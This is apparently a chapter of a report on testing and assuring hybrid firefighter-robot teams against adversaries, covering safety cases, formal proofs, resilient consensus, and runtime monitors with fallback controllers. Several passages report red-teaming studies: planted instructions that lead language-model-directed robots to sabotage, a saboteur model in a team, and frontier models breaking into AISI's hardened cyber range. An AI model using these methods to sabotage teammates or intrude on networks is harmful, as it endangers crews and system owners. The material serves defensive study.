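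Testers should also report how hard they tried, in hours of expert work, attempts, money or computing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed how long its experts take to find a general way around AI models' safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, yet every system tested still had some weakness. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden the improvement. The computing limit also matters, because AISI has found that raising it changes an AI agent's measured ability.

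Testers can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but their failure to find one is weak evidence of safety. The formula for failure-free missions does not apply, because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of what an opponent might try. Even 300 failed attacks may all be variations on one ineffective method.

The *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes automated tools that looked for simulated missions in which false satellite positions could indirectly make drones collide. One tool succeeded in 48.8% of cases on average. It used a map of how the drones influence one another, which raised its success rate more than tenfold. Without the map, it would have found a weakness in fewer than 5% of cases, even though the swarms were just as vulnerable.

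A buyer can check how good testers are at finding weaknesses by secretly planting some and counting how many they find. If they find only two out of ten, their failure to find any real ones is little evidence that none exist. Even finding all ten shows only that they can find weaknesses like the planted ones.

### Recent attacks on robots and teams

Two evaluations from 2026 measured how often physical robots completed simple tasks with and without an attack on what their cameras saw. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers two control models, RDT and Pi0. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) repeated each task 50 times in each condition. Its testers had grey-box access and had seen only the beginning of the robot's movements.

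| Evaluation | Task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, RDT | Grab a roller | 55% | 23% |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, RDT | Adjust a bottle | 65% | 28% |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Pi0 | Grab a roller | 76% | 36% |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Pi0 | Adjust a bottle | 72% | 35% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | Put a bottle in a pot | 72% | 12% |
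| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | Move a toy between bowls | 58% | 8% |

These are large effects, but the robots failed about a quarter of the time or more even without interference, so no fire service would rely on them yet. The results concern a way of controlling robots that is spreading quickly, and a hardened product might do better. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, 82% to 84% of the performance loss in simulation carried over to the real robot, which gives some measure of how far to trust a simulator. Extra cameras were not a full defence, as success still fell by 14% to 19% when only one camera could see the tampering.

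None of these robots had a human teammate who might have noticed something wrong. The human teammates in the Arizona aircraft experiment usually missed the hijacking, though, so a fire service should test whether its own crew would notice an attack.

Teams give an adversary more opportunities to attack. The swarm tools succeeded more often in larger swarms. The second tool's average success rate was 60.2% against one common method of controlling a swarm and 86.5% against another. Adding drones could therefore protect a team against independent battery failures while making it easier for an adversary to cause collisions.

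*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) uses planted instructions to test teams directed by language models. It counts how often a robot attempts sabotage separately from how often the sabotage succeeds, and records whether the robot returns to its job afterwards. The distinction matters because a robot that tries to break something and fails is no more trustworthy than one that succeeds, and its next version may succeed. The evaluation also dropped two tasks that the robots completed 10% and 0% of the time without any attack. Keeping such tasks would make the results misleading, because a team that cannot do its job will appear immune to sabotage.

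*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) examines how much harm one compromised robot can do before its teammates detect it, in a team of four that survey an area and pool their measurements. This is closer to what concerns a commander than a success rate is. Mathematical proofs can set an upper limit on what a lying robot can achieve, but the limit holds only under the stated assumptions.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), however, found that a saboteur reduced a team's performance only slightly. In its tests, teams of language models ranked items for surviving on the Moon or at sea, with one member told to sabotage the ranking. Discussion apparently diluted the saboteur's view, just as it diluted a real expert's view in other trials. This protection depends on every member being able to judge the question. If only one robot has been in the basement, no other member has a reading to compare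 with its report.

*DASH* (2025) simulated a team with a human analyst, an AI and ground robots under repeated attack. When the members were at their most vulnerable, the best-defended team completed over 80% of its missions, while the undefended team completed about 10%. The simulation suggests that sharing information and deceiving the attacker work well together. However, its designers chose how vulnerable each member was, including the person, so the percentages don't predict how a real team would perform.

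### How quickly an attacker's costs change

The assumption that an attack would cost too much can become false within months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, became the first to complete AISI's simulated break-in to a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that this took five months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours.

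AISI published the results in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

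Someone who had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only attacker would have seen every attack fail and had good reason to think the network secure. The network would have been just as weak, but the attacker was not good enough to expose the weakness.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models start further inside than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a larger budget or human help could improve it. The caveats are good reasons to doubt that $168 would buy a break-in at a well-defended fire service, but skilled work on an attack has still become much cheaper.

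Zero Energy contained no robots, but a hybrid team's tablet, map server and radio links depend on computers that people can attack in similar ways. An intruder who controls the map can mark an unsearched room green without attacking a robot.

AISI also tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that trend. Over two years, tasks would become eight times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. A fire service that buys robots to last ten years would need to repeat its adversarial tests whenever much stronger models appear, even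 if it hasn't changed the robots.

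## Mathematical proofs and live monitoring of team behaviour

A fire service can test only some of the situations its team might face, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation included in its model. During the mission, a monitor can respond when the real building differs from that model. Researchers have also proved limits on the harm a compromised robot can do to its teammates.

### How a program checks every case

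Model checking is the proof method that roboticists use most, according to *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025). An engineer writes down the states a system can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. A program then checks every possible sequence of steps for one that breaks a rule.

Suppose two robots and a firefighter share a corridor of five cells that is too narrow for them to pass each other. Robot A is in cell 1, the firefighter in cell 3 and robot B in cell 5. On each turn, one of them may step into an empty neighbouring cell. The rule is that no robot moves into an occupied cell.

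The program starts from the arrangement (1, 3, 5) and lists the four that can follow it: (2, 3, 5), (1, 2, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (1, 3, 4). It does the same for each of those, skips any arrangement it has already listed, and stops when it finds no new ones. Three occupants could stand in separate cells in 60 ways, but the program reaches only 10 of them because the occupants cannot pass each other. No step between these 10 takes a robot into an occupied cell, so the rule holds for missions of any length.

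The proof is this easy because it treats looking and moving as a single step. Real robots look first and move a moment later. If the engineer adds that delay, the program finds a failure in three steps: robot A sees that cell 2 is empty, the firefighter steps back into it, and robot A moves in. Engineers call this sequence a counterexample, and it shows them what to fix. The robots could avoid each other by reserving cells over the radio, but the firefighter won't reserve hers, so near her they would have to move slowly enough to stop before hitting her.

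Robots that never move would also satisfy the rule, so engineers also check "liveness" requirements, meaning that something good eventually happens. If robot A needs to reach cell 5 and robot B needs to reach cell 1, the program will show that no sequence of steps gets them both there.

The number of states grows quickly with the size of the team and the detail of the model. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes work with models that included probabilities and very closely followed the robots' real controllers. Checking these models was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

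### What model checking found in a swarm

The alpha algorithm is a set of simple rules meant to keep a swarm of robots in radio contact, roughly by making a robot turn back when it loses contact with the others. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) used model checking to test whether a swarm following these rules would always reconnect. Three robots on a five-by-five grid would not always do so. With four robots, the program had not finished after five days. The researchers then restricted the starting positions, and the program found a counterexample. This proved that four robots can also fail to reconnect, although proving that they always reconnect would have required the full search.

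Earlier researchers had modelled the same algorithm differently and got different results. *Symmetry Reduction* describes its own model as closer to the algorithm's intended behaviour, but leaves open whether either model is wrong. A user who is told that an algorithm has been verified needs to know which model of it was used.

Winfield and Nembrini studied how faulty robots affect a swarm that follows these rules. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that a robot that worked except for its wheels kept the whole swarm from moving on. A robot that had failed completely would probably have done less harm, because the others would have lost contact with it and left it behind. Proofs about single robots would not reveal this. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that engineers may verify each robot in a mixed team by a different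 method, and that it is unclear how best to connect those results with a proof about the team.

Trying to prove properties of a design can improve it even before a proof is complete. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), engineers combined formal models with simulations at two levels of detail and with real robots. They found that the swarm broke some of its requirements both in the two simulations and in reality. The verification engineers' comments also led the designers to add an explicit state for dropping off a load.

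### When proof, simulation and experiment disagreed

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used three methods to check one small piece of teamwork, in which a humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and hands it to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed for factory use and at least 60% for research.

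| Stage | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Ten people with the real robot | 88 of 100 |
| Corrected simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

The first simulation's results differed from the model's because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the model did not allow for. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg only three times, less often than in the simulation. In the trials with people, the robot dropped the leg twice. Its sensors missed the person's pull seven times and the position of the hand three times.

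Adding these sensor errors to the formal model hardly changed its result, because the model let the robot repeat a reading until it was right, whereas the measured error rates applied to whole handovers. When the researchers allowed only one reading per sensor, the predicted success rate fell to 90.0%, and adding the dropped legs lowered it to 88.2%. In the corrected simulation, the robot's control program also crashed once in 500 runs because its motion planner took too long to respond. This never happened in the trials with people. Including the crash in the model lowered the predicted success rate to 88.0%.

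Webster and colleagues conclude that agreement between the experiment, the simulation and the model justifies more confidence in the result than the experiment alone. The gain is small, because they had used the experiment's failure rates to correct both the simulation and the model. With only 100 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 93%, so agreement to within 0.2 percentage points means little. The disagreements were more useful because they exposed a missing kind of failure and a mistake in how the model treated the sensors.

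The model gave a probability of 1 that the robot would never let go before the person was ready. This safety result needs particular caution because the researchers assumed that the person was always attentive and that the sensors never reported readiness by mistake. The proof therefore does not cover a firefighter who turns away to answer the radio. The researchers ruled out mistaken reports because none had occurred in the trials, but none could have, since everyone was ready every time. The volunteers had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and eight of the ten worked in robotics or studied it.

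The model also left out speed and distance to keep the number of states manageable, and the final version had 15,623. In 20 of 98 recorded trials, the real robot broke a speed limit that the model could not represent.

Engineers have since combined methods in a similar way for more dangerous work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a drone that searches for a fire on a building's wall, flies close and sprays it. The drone's engineers generated tests from a digital model, compared its behaviour with what they expected, and verified properties of the software, the aircraft and the scenario. The overview also reports that the difficulty of showing that AI is safe for specific operations still limits its use in the nuclear industry.

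### Reaching agreement when a member lies

The discussion so far has assumed that the robots are honest. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how many participants a group needs to agree on an order if some of them may lie. With unsigned messages, a group with f liars needs at least 3f + 1 participants, which means at least four for one liar and seven for two.

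Three team members are too few to guarantee agreement on an order if one of them may send conflicting or false messages. Suppose the tablet program orders two robots either to search the basement or to leave it, and the robots compare the orders they received. Robot A was ordered to search, but robot B reports an order to leave. Robot A cannot tell whether the program sent two different orders or robot B's report is false. It must obey the program if the report is false, and because it cannot rule that out, it must obey whenever the orders appear to conflict. The same reasoning applies to robot B. A faulty program can therefore send one robot into the basement and the other out of it.

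A third robot solves the problem. Each robot passes on the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If one robot passes on a false order, the other two still have two correct copies each. If the program sends different orders to different robots, three working robots all have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues show that a group can cope with any number of liars if nobody can forge a signature, because robot B then cannot invent an order that the program never signed. But a signature only identifies the sender and doesn't guarantee that the message is true, and an adversary who captures a robot may also get its signing key.

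The result for unsigned messages also depends on three assumptions: every message arrives, receivers know who sent it, and they can detect a missing one. Jamming violates the first and impersonation the second. Even when all three hold, the group may agree on something false, because honest robots will all obey a bad order if everyone received the same one.

### Filtering out extreme values

Robots often need to agree on a number instead of an order, and most can communicate only with nearby robots. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed a simple rule for this. Suppose several robots are estimating the distance in metres to a leak along a corridor, and the designer allows for one robot that sends false estimates. A robot whose own estimate is 12 receives 10, 11, 13, 14 and 100 from its neighbours.

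1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Of those larger than its own, it drops the largest, which is 100.
3. Of those smaller than its own, it drops the smallest, which is 10.
4. It averages the remaining 11, 13 and 14 with its own 12, and gets 12.5.

A plain average of all six numbers would have been 26.7. To allow for F liars, the robot drops up to F values on each side but always keeps its own. It then repeats the process with its neighbours' new values.

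The robot discards values without identifying the liars, and here it probably discarded an honest 10 along with the false 100. As long as there are at most F liars, every value it keeps is still within the range of the honest robots' values. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest robots' estimates therefore never leave the range in which they started, regardless of the network's structure. A liar that reports 13.9 can still pull the estimates upwards, but not beyond the highest honest one.

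This guarantee can be dangerous if the robots are not all measuring the same thing. Suppose they share gas readings, and only the robot in the print shop detects gas. Its neighbours discard its reading as extreme and stay at zero. The print-shop robot receives several zeros, discards one and averages the rest with its own reading, so its value falls towards zero with each round. The team then agrees that the building is clear, although no robot has sent false data. The rule suits something that every robot can estimate, such as the position of a landmark, but not a danger that only one of them has detected.

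### The links that the guarantee needs

Whether the robots eventually agree depends on which robots can communicate with each other, not only on how many links they have. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network that fails to reach agreement. For example, eight robots might be split evenly between two floors, each able to communicate with the other three on its floor and with one on the other floor. Those downstairs put the leak at 10 metres and those upstairs put it at 20. If the rule allows for one liar, every robot discards the single value from the other floor as extreme, so the two floors never agree, even though all eight robots are honest. By the usual measure this network is well connected, since an attacker would have to disable four robots to cut it in two.

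LeBlanc and colleagues found the exact condition for a fixed network with at most F liars, each of which sends the same value to all its neighbours. With one liar, for any two groups of robots with no members in common, either every robot in one of the groups must receive values from at least two robots outside its own group, or at least two robots across both groups must do so. For F liars, "two robots" becomes "F + 1 robots" throughout. They call a network that meets this condition (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. The network on two floors fails the condition because no robot receives values from more than one robot on the other floor.

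Moving robots keep gaining and losing links. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds if the network meets the condition at all times, but that this is difficult to check. Checking every pair of groups involves 3,025 pairs for eight robots and about 1.7 billion for twenty. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking a closely related condition is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

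Jamming can break the condition in seconds. A robot left with one neighbour discards that neighbour's value whenever it differs from its own, so it keeps using its old estimate. That estimate is still within the honest range, but the firefighter's team no longer shares one estimate.

The result is worse when more robots send false values than the rule allows. If the robot at 12 receives 10, 11, 13, 100 and 100, it drops only one of the false values and its estimate jumps to 34. An adversary can do this without capturing two robots, because one radio can send messages under several identities. In a simulation in *Crowd Vetting* (2020), a filter that could handle one fake robot failed with two. Adding a check on the robots' identities solved the problem.

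### Telling real robots from fake ones

In a Sybil attack, one attacker pretends to be many participants to gain influence. Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, detect such attacks from the way radio signals travel. A signal reaches the receiver directly and also bounces off walls, so it might arrive strongly from 40 degrees and weakly from 60. A robot can measure this pattern with an ordinary Wi-Fi card by turning on the spot. If ten supposed robots are one transmitter, their signals all arrive from the same directions, whatever positions they claim.

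In indoor tests with two drones and ten ground robots, the method detected 96% of fake identities. In one task, the drones had to position themselves to serve the ground robots. They ended up an average of 3 cm from the best positions, even when more than three quarters of the identities were fake.

The attackers had one antenna each, and none of the checking drones was compromised. The method is also little help in detecting a real robot that an adversary has taken over. If that robot uses only its own name and transmits from its own position, its signal looks genuine, and it can still send false gas readings.

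Single measurements are unreliable, so a robot needs many of them, and waiting takes time. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let robots start work immediately but give their neighbours little influence at first:

new value = λ × starting value + (1 − λ) × average over itself and trusted neighbours

The weight λ starts high and falls as evidence builds up. If it falls slowly, the robots end up close to the result they would have reached without liars, but take a long time. If it falls quickly, they agree sooner on a worse result.

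How long it takes to judge whether a neighbour is honest depends on how good the measurements are. Each measurement gives a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no information. If honest neighbours score 0.6 on average, the formula that Ballotta and colleagues use guarantees that the risk of misjudging an honest neighbour is below 5% after 150 measurements. If they average 0.75, only 24 measurements are needed. The researchers tested the method only in simulations of cars driving in a convoy.

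Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, went further by having each robot trust no neighbour until the evidence is strong enough. A robot that tests the same neighbour repeatedly will eventually be misled by a lucky run of scores, so they used a statistical method that limits the chance of this over the whole mission to a level the designer chooses, such as 5%.

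The researchers tested their method on real robots that had to agree on a direction of travel. Five robots were honest. Three malicious robots each pretended to be two more, so malicious identities outnumbered honest robots nine to five. The researchers replayed the radio measurements from 35 trials through their method and an older one. Their method never classified a malicious identity as trustworthy, and it correctly classified every honest one after about 40 measurements per link. The older method also eventually excluded the malicious identities, but by then they had pulled the agreed direction outside the honest robots' range in every trial.

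A second experiment is more like the office building scenario. Three robots built a shared map of a room with a victim in it, while an attacker replaced most of one robot's messages. Without protection, the map showed a false obstacle on the direct route to the victim, and a real hazard blended into the wall. With protection, the map differed by about 2.3 cm on average from one made without an attack. The attacker used no fake identities, so the robots looked for unusual message rates instead of checking signal directions.

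These are impressive results against attackers who outnumber the honest robots, a case the filtering rule cannot handle. The method still needs a detector that does better than chance, and an adversary who can fool the detector can earn trust. Kaminsky and colleagues also assume that the same links are compromised throughout. The guarantee therefore does not cover a robot that behaves well for an hour before an adversary takes it over, which may be the most worrying case for a fire crew.

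Satellite signals can also provide evidence. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) used recordings from real drones and ground vehicles and found that scores based on signal strength, timing and similar features were clearly lower when someone was faking the GPS signal.

Sometimes sending a robot to look is the better way to check a claim. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies robots that are directed by language models and receive claims that may be false. Checking every claim took the most effort, so the proposed method first checks those that could affect the mission. The robots often finished the job before they had checked everything. Leaving claims unchecked saves time on a delivery, but an unchecked claim about a room may matter to a firefighter who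 later has to escape through it.

### Monitors and simpler controllers

A runtime monitor might check that a robot stays below a maximum speed near people or does not cross a set boundary. For the office team, a rule could turn a green room grey two minutes after its robot's last report. In the Arizona aircraft experiment, a monitor with its own position data could have compared the hijacked pilot's stated destination with the aircraft's route every second.

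Some monitors can also take control away from the software that normally drives a robot. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard design. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe does the normal work, a simple controller is available to keep the robot safe, and the monitor triggers the switch between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the normal work. Engineers can therefore prove that a braking routine works without proving anything about the neural network that searches for gas.

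The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, the monitor checks for obstacles every 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second each second. The robot may travel this far before it stops:

2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.4 metres

If smoke cuts sensor range to 1.5 metres, the monitor will detect an obstacle too late. The robot must then slow to about 1.5 metres per second, even if the path seems clear.

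*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates, while a robot is operating, the conditions from which a simple controller can recover. The method also switches between several simple controllers to suit the situation. It kept a mobile robot safe despite deliberately introduced faults.

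A monitor that relies on the same camera as the main controller will miss the same obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends that the monitor use different algorithms or kinds of sensor, though thick smoke can block both cameras and laser scanners.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is an obvious choice for the simple behaviour because a stationary robot won't run into anyone, but it can create other dangers. A robot that stops in a doorway may trap the firefighter behind it, much as CSIRO's broken tracked robot blocked a route through the cave. A vehicle that stops under fire becomes an easier target. Flood water may rise over a robot that stops in a basement, and a hovering drone has to land before its battery runs out. An adversary who knows that a robot stops for people could block a staircase with a mannequin.

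*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors mainly dealt with problems such as collisions and leaving the road. Its monitor also checks whether, after a command, the car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A rescue robot could use a similar check to make sure it keeps enough battery to clear the only exit.

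Driving to higher ground, moving behind cover or returning to the last place with radio contact may be safer than stopping. But these all depend on the robot tracking its position, and it may need a fallback because it has lost that position. A fire service has to choose a fallback for each kind of place and failure, and the crew needs to know which one to expect. In a flooding basement, a robot with a working map could climb the stairs, while a lost one might be better off sounding an alarm and keeping out of the doorway.

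### Whether a proof about a model helps a user

All these guarantees depend on conditions that a proof cannot establish by itself. Crews can watch for signs that some of those conditions no longer hold.

| Method | What has to be true | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The model includes every relevant event, the software matches it, and people act as it describes | Someone squeezes past a robot in the "impassable" corridor |
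| Agreement with unsigned messages | At most f of 3f + 1 members lie, messages arrive, and receivers know the senders | Messages go missing or come from unknown senders |
| Filtering | At most F members lie, the links meet the condition, and everyone measures the same thing | A robot loses links, or one reading differs sharply for a good reason |
| Radio identity checks | The detector beats chance, and no link becomes compromised during the mission | A trusted robot's signal or behaviour suddenly changes |
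| Monitor with a fallback | Sensors, including learned perception, notice the danger in time, and the fallback is safe in that place | Smoke thickens, water rises, or a robot nears a doorway |

Proofs are about models, so their results may not hold in the buildings where firefighters work. BERT 2's first model, for example, produced a near-perfect score that was correct for the model but wrong for the robot. The software may also differ from the model. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System* calls it an open question how to ensure that code correctly represents its model. People are even harder to represent, and engineers sometimes leave them out. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) notes that one published set of patterns for writing robots' mission requirements does not explicitly include the human team member.

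A proof can show users exactly which assumption to watch. For the filtering rule, a tablet can count each robot's links and warn the crew when there are too few. Test reports rarely identify so precisely what to watch. This approach works less well for BERT 2, because the researchers assumed a perfect grip without realising it. They did not think of a dropped leg until they saw one in the simulation, and nobody can watch an assumption that is missing from the list. Proofs are therefore most useful for narrow rules about software, such as when a room on the map may turn green, and least useful for predicting what people and grippers will do.

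The number of liars is an explicit assumption, but no instrument shows how many there are. A designer might allow for one liar because an adversary could probably steal only one robot. But if all the robots run the same software, they may all become liars within minutes. Buying more of the same robots would satisfy the formula without making the team harder to deceive.

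## Safety arguments, approval rules and what reaches the user

A fire service has to combine test results, proofs about the map software and reports from exercises before it lets anyone follow robots into a building. This evidence covers different parts of the team and rests on different assumptions. A safety case sets out how the evidence supports a single claim, so that someone outside the project can look for gaps.

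### A safety case for the firefighters' robots

In 2022, the University of York published a method for building such arguments, called Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). Engineers first describe where the machine will work and what decisions it will make there. They look for situations in which those decisions could hurt somebody, define a safe way of operating, and derive requirements for the design. They then have to show that the design meets the requirements, that they have dealt with failures of the machine itself, and that the machine stays safe if it leaves its operating limits.

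Robots in a fire will often face conditions outside those they were approved for. For example, a robot approved for rooms below 50°C may be in one when the ceiling catches fire. The safety case has to show that the robot will detect the heat and respond safely, such as by moving clear of the door.

A short version of the case for the office building might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the case | Content |
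|---|---|
| Claim | A firefighter who follows the procedure enters a room with dangerous gas, without any warning, at most once in 10,000 entries |
| Operating limits | Natural gas leaks in offices, below 50°C, light smoke, software version 4.2, nobody interfering with the team |
| Hazards | A sensor misses gas, the map puts a reading in the wrong room, a green room goes out of date, a robot blocks the exit |
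| Evidence | 299 leak tests of the robot's sensor and 299 of the hand-held detector without a miss, a proof that rooms turn grey two minutes after the last report, 40 exercises with full crews |
| Remaining doubt | Whether both detectors can fail together, and whether tired crews still follow the procedure |

The procedure tells the firefighter to check every green room with her own detector at the door. Suppose one room in ten that she enters contains dangerous gas. The tests support a miss rate below 1% for each detector. If the two fail independently, the risk per entry is at most

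0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten times better than the claim. But suppose a fifth of the robot's misses have a cause that also blinds her detector. The risk is then

0.1 × 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,800, and the claim is false even though every test result is the same. The service needs a further test, in which both detectors face the same fumes, heat and damp at once. Without writing the argument down, it might never have noticed that this test was missing.

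A safety case can also give false reassurance. Engineers had recently completed one for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the engineers had missed the danger partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was safe. A fire service should therefore pay someone to argue that the safety case's claim is false.

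### Tracing a failure through two decision loops

People listing hazards tend to think about broken equipment and can easily overlook failures that occur when a person acts on a machine's output. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to find these failures while a system is still being designed. The method treats the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, interprets, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds.

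The analyst draws both loops side by side and marks every point where one member's action becomes something the other observes. At each point, the analyst asks a set of general questions about what could go wrong, and adapts the answers to the job in hand. The last step is to trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Here are the questions about a machine's output, applied to a room that turns green on the firefighter's tablet:

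| Property | Question about the green room |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is a green room really free of dangerous gas? |
| Bias | Do the errors cluster, for example in rooms with high ceilings? |
| Variability | Do the same readings always produce the same colour? |
| Stability | Can a tiny change in a reading flip the colour? |
| Uncertainty | Does green look the same after one reading as after twenty? |
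| Robustness | What happens to the colour in solvent fumes? |

Another question is whether the person uses the output as its designer intended. The firefighter who takes off her mask in a room marked green on the map is misusing it by this test, though she has no reason to think so.

Suppose a room on a firefighter's map turns amber when gas reaches 10% of the concentration that could explode. If the readings wander between 9% and 11%, the room flickers between green and amber. The firefighter may then stop looking at the map and miss the rooms it shows correctly. The flicker comes from using a single threshold. The designer can stop it by making the room turn amber at 10% and return to green only below 5%. Larwood and colleagues recommend looking for places like this, where one part of a team can damp a failure that another part would amplify.

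Larwood and colleagues give the example of an invented program that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. The idea came from a real incident in 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. If the program's advice takes too long to understand, the controller may learn to ignore it or may accept it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept advice, since accepting all of it may be as worrying as accepting none.

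The method needs only a diagram and people who know the job. The example shows that it can identify plausible failures, but not that it finds more of them than other methods do. Its questions mostly concern accidents. Larwood and colleagues leave a set of security questions for later work, so a fire service would have to add its own, such as who else could turn a room green.

### How an adversary makes a safety case expire

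The claim about the robots assumed that nobody would interfere. If somebody spills solvent near the valve and the robot misses the gas every time, only the hand-held detector still protects the firefighter, and her risk becomes

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in 1,000 entries. That is ten times the claimed limit, although the robot has not changed and all its test results are still correct.

The case must therefore state what it assumes about the opponent, for example that an intruder can enter the building and steal one robot but cannot alter the robots' software. That assumption would no longer hold if, for example, someone published a flaw in the robots' radio, stole from the supplier, or released an AI model that made such flaws much easier to find. An expiry date alone would not protect the crew, because someone could publish a flaw the day after the service renewed the case.

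The service also needs a weaker claim ready for when the main one expires. If it no longer trusts the map, it could treat every room as unsearched and use the robots only for their cameras, if it still has reason to trust the video. Crews would lose some of the benefit but would not have to improvise.

Some safety cases will become invalid without their users knowing, because an opponent who finds a weakness has good reason to keep it secret. Unexplained disagreements between the robots and the hand-held detectors may be the only sign, so somebody has to record and review them.

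### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off the attack or request input from its operator. Officials set the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so a soldier cannot learn from the directive how often a weapon may fail.

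It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding, two of whom are the same. They must review a weapon again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The firefighters' safety case needs an expiry clause like the one for countermeasures, although that clause covers only countermeasures that somebody expects.

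The directive's wide exceptions to senior review include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify, although the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are among the best-documented failures of human supervision. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and design.

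The directive does not apply to unarmed robots, so it would not cover a scout drone that reports a bus as an armoured vehicle. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would suit a hybrid team better, because the error may come from a member that carries no weapon. The term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning, which Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes as a critical gap.

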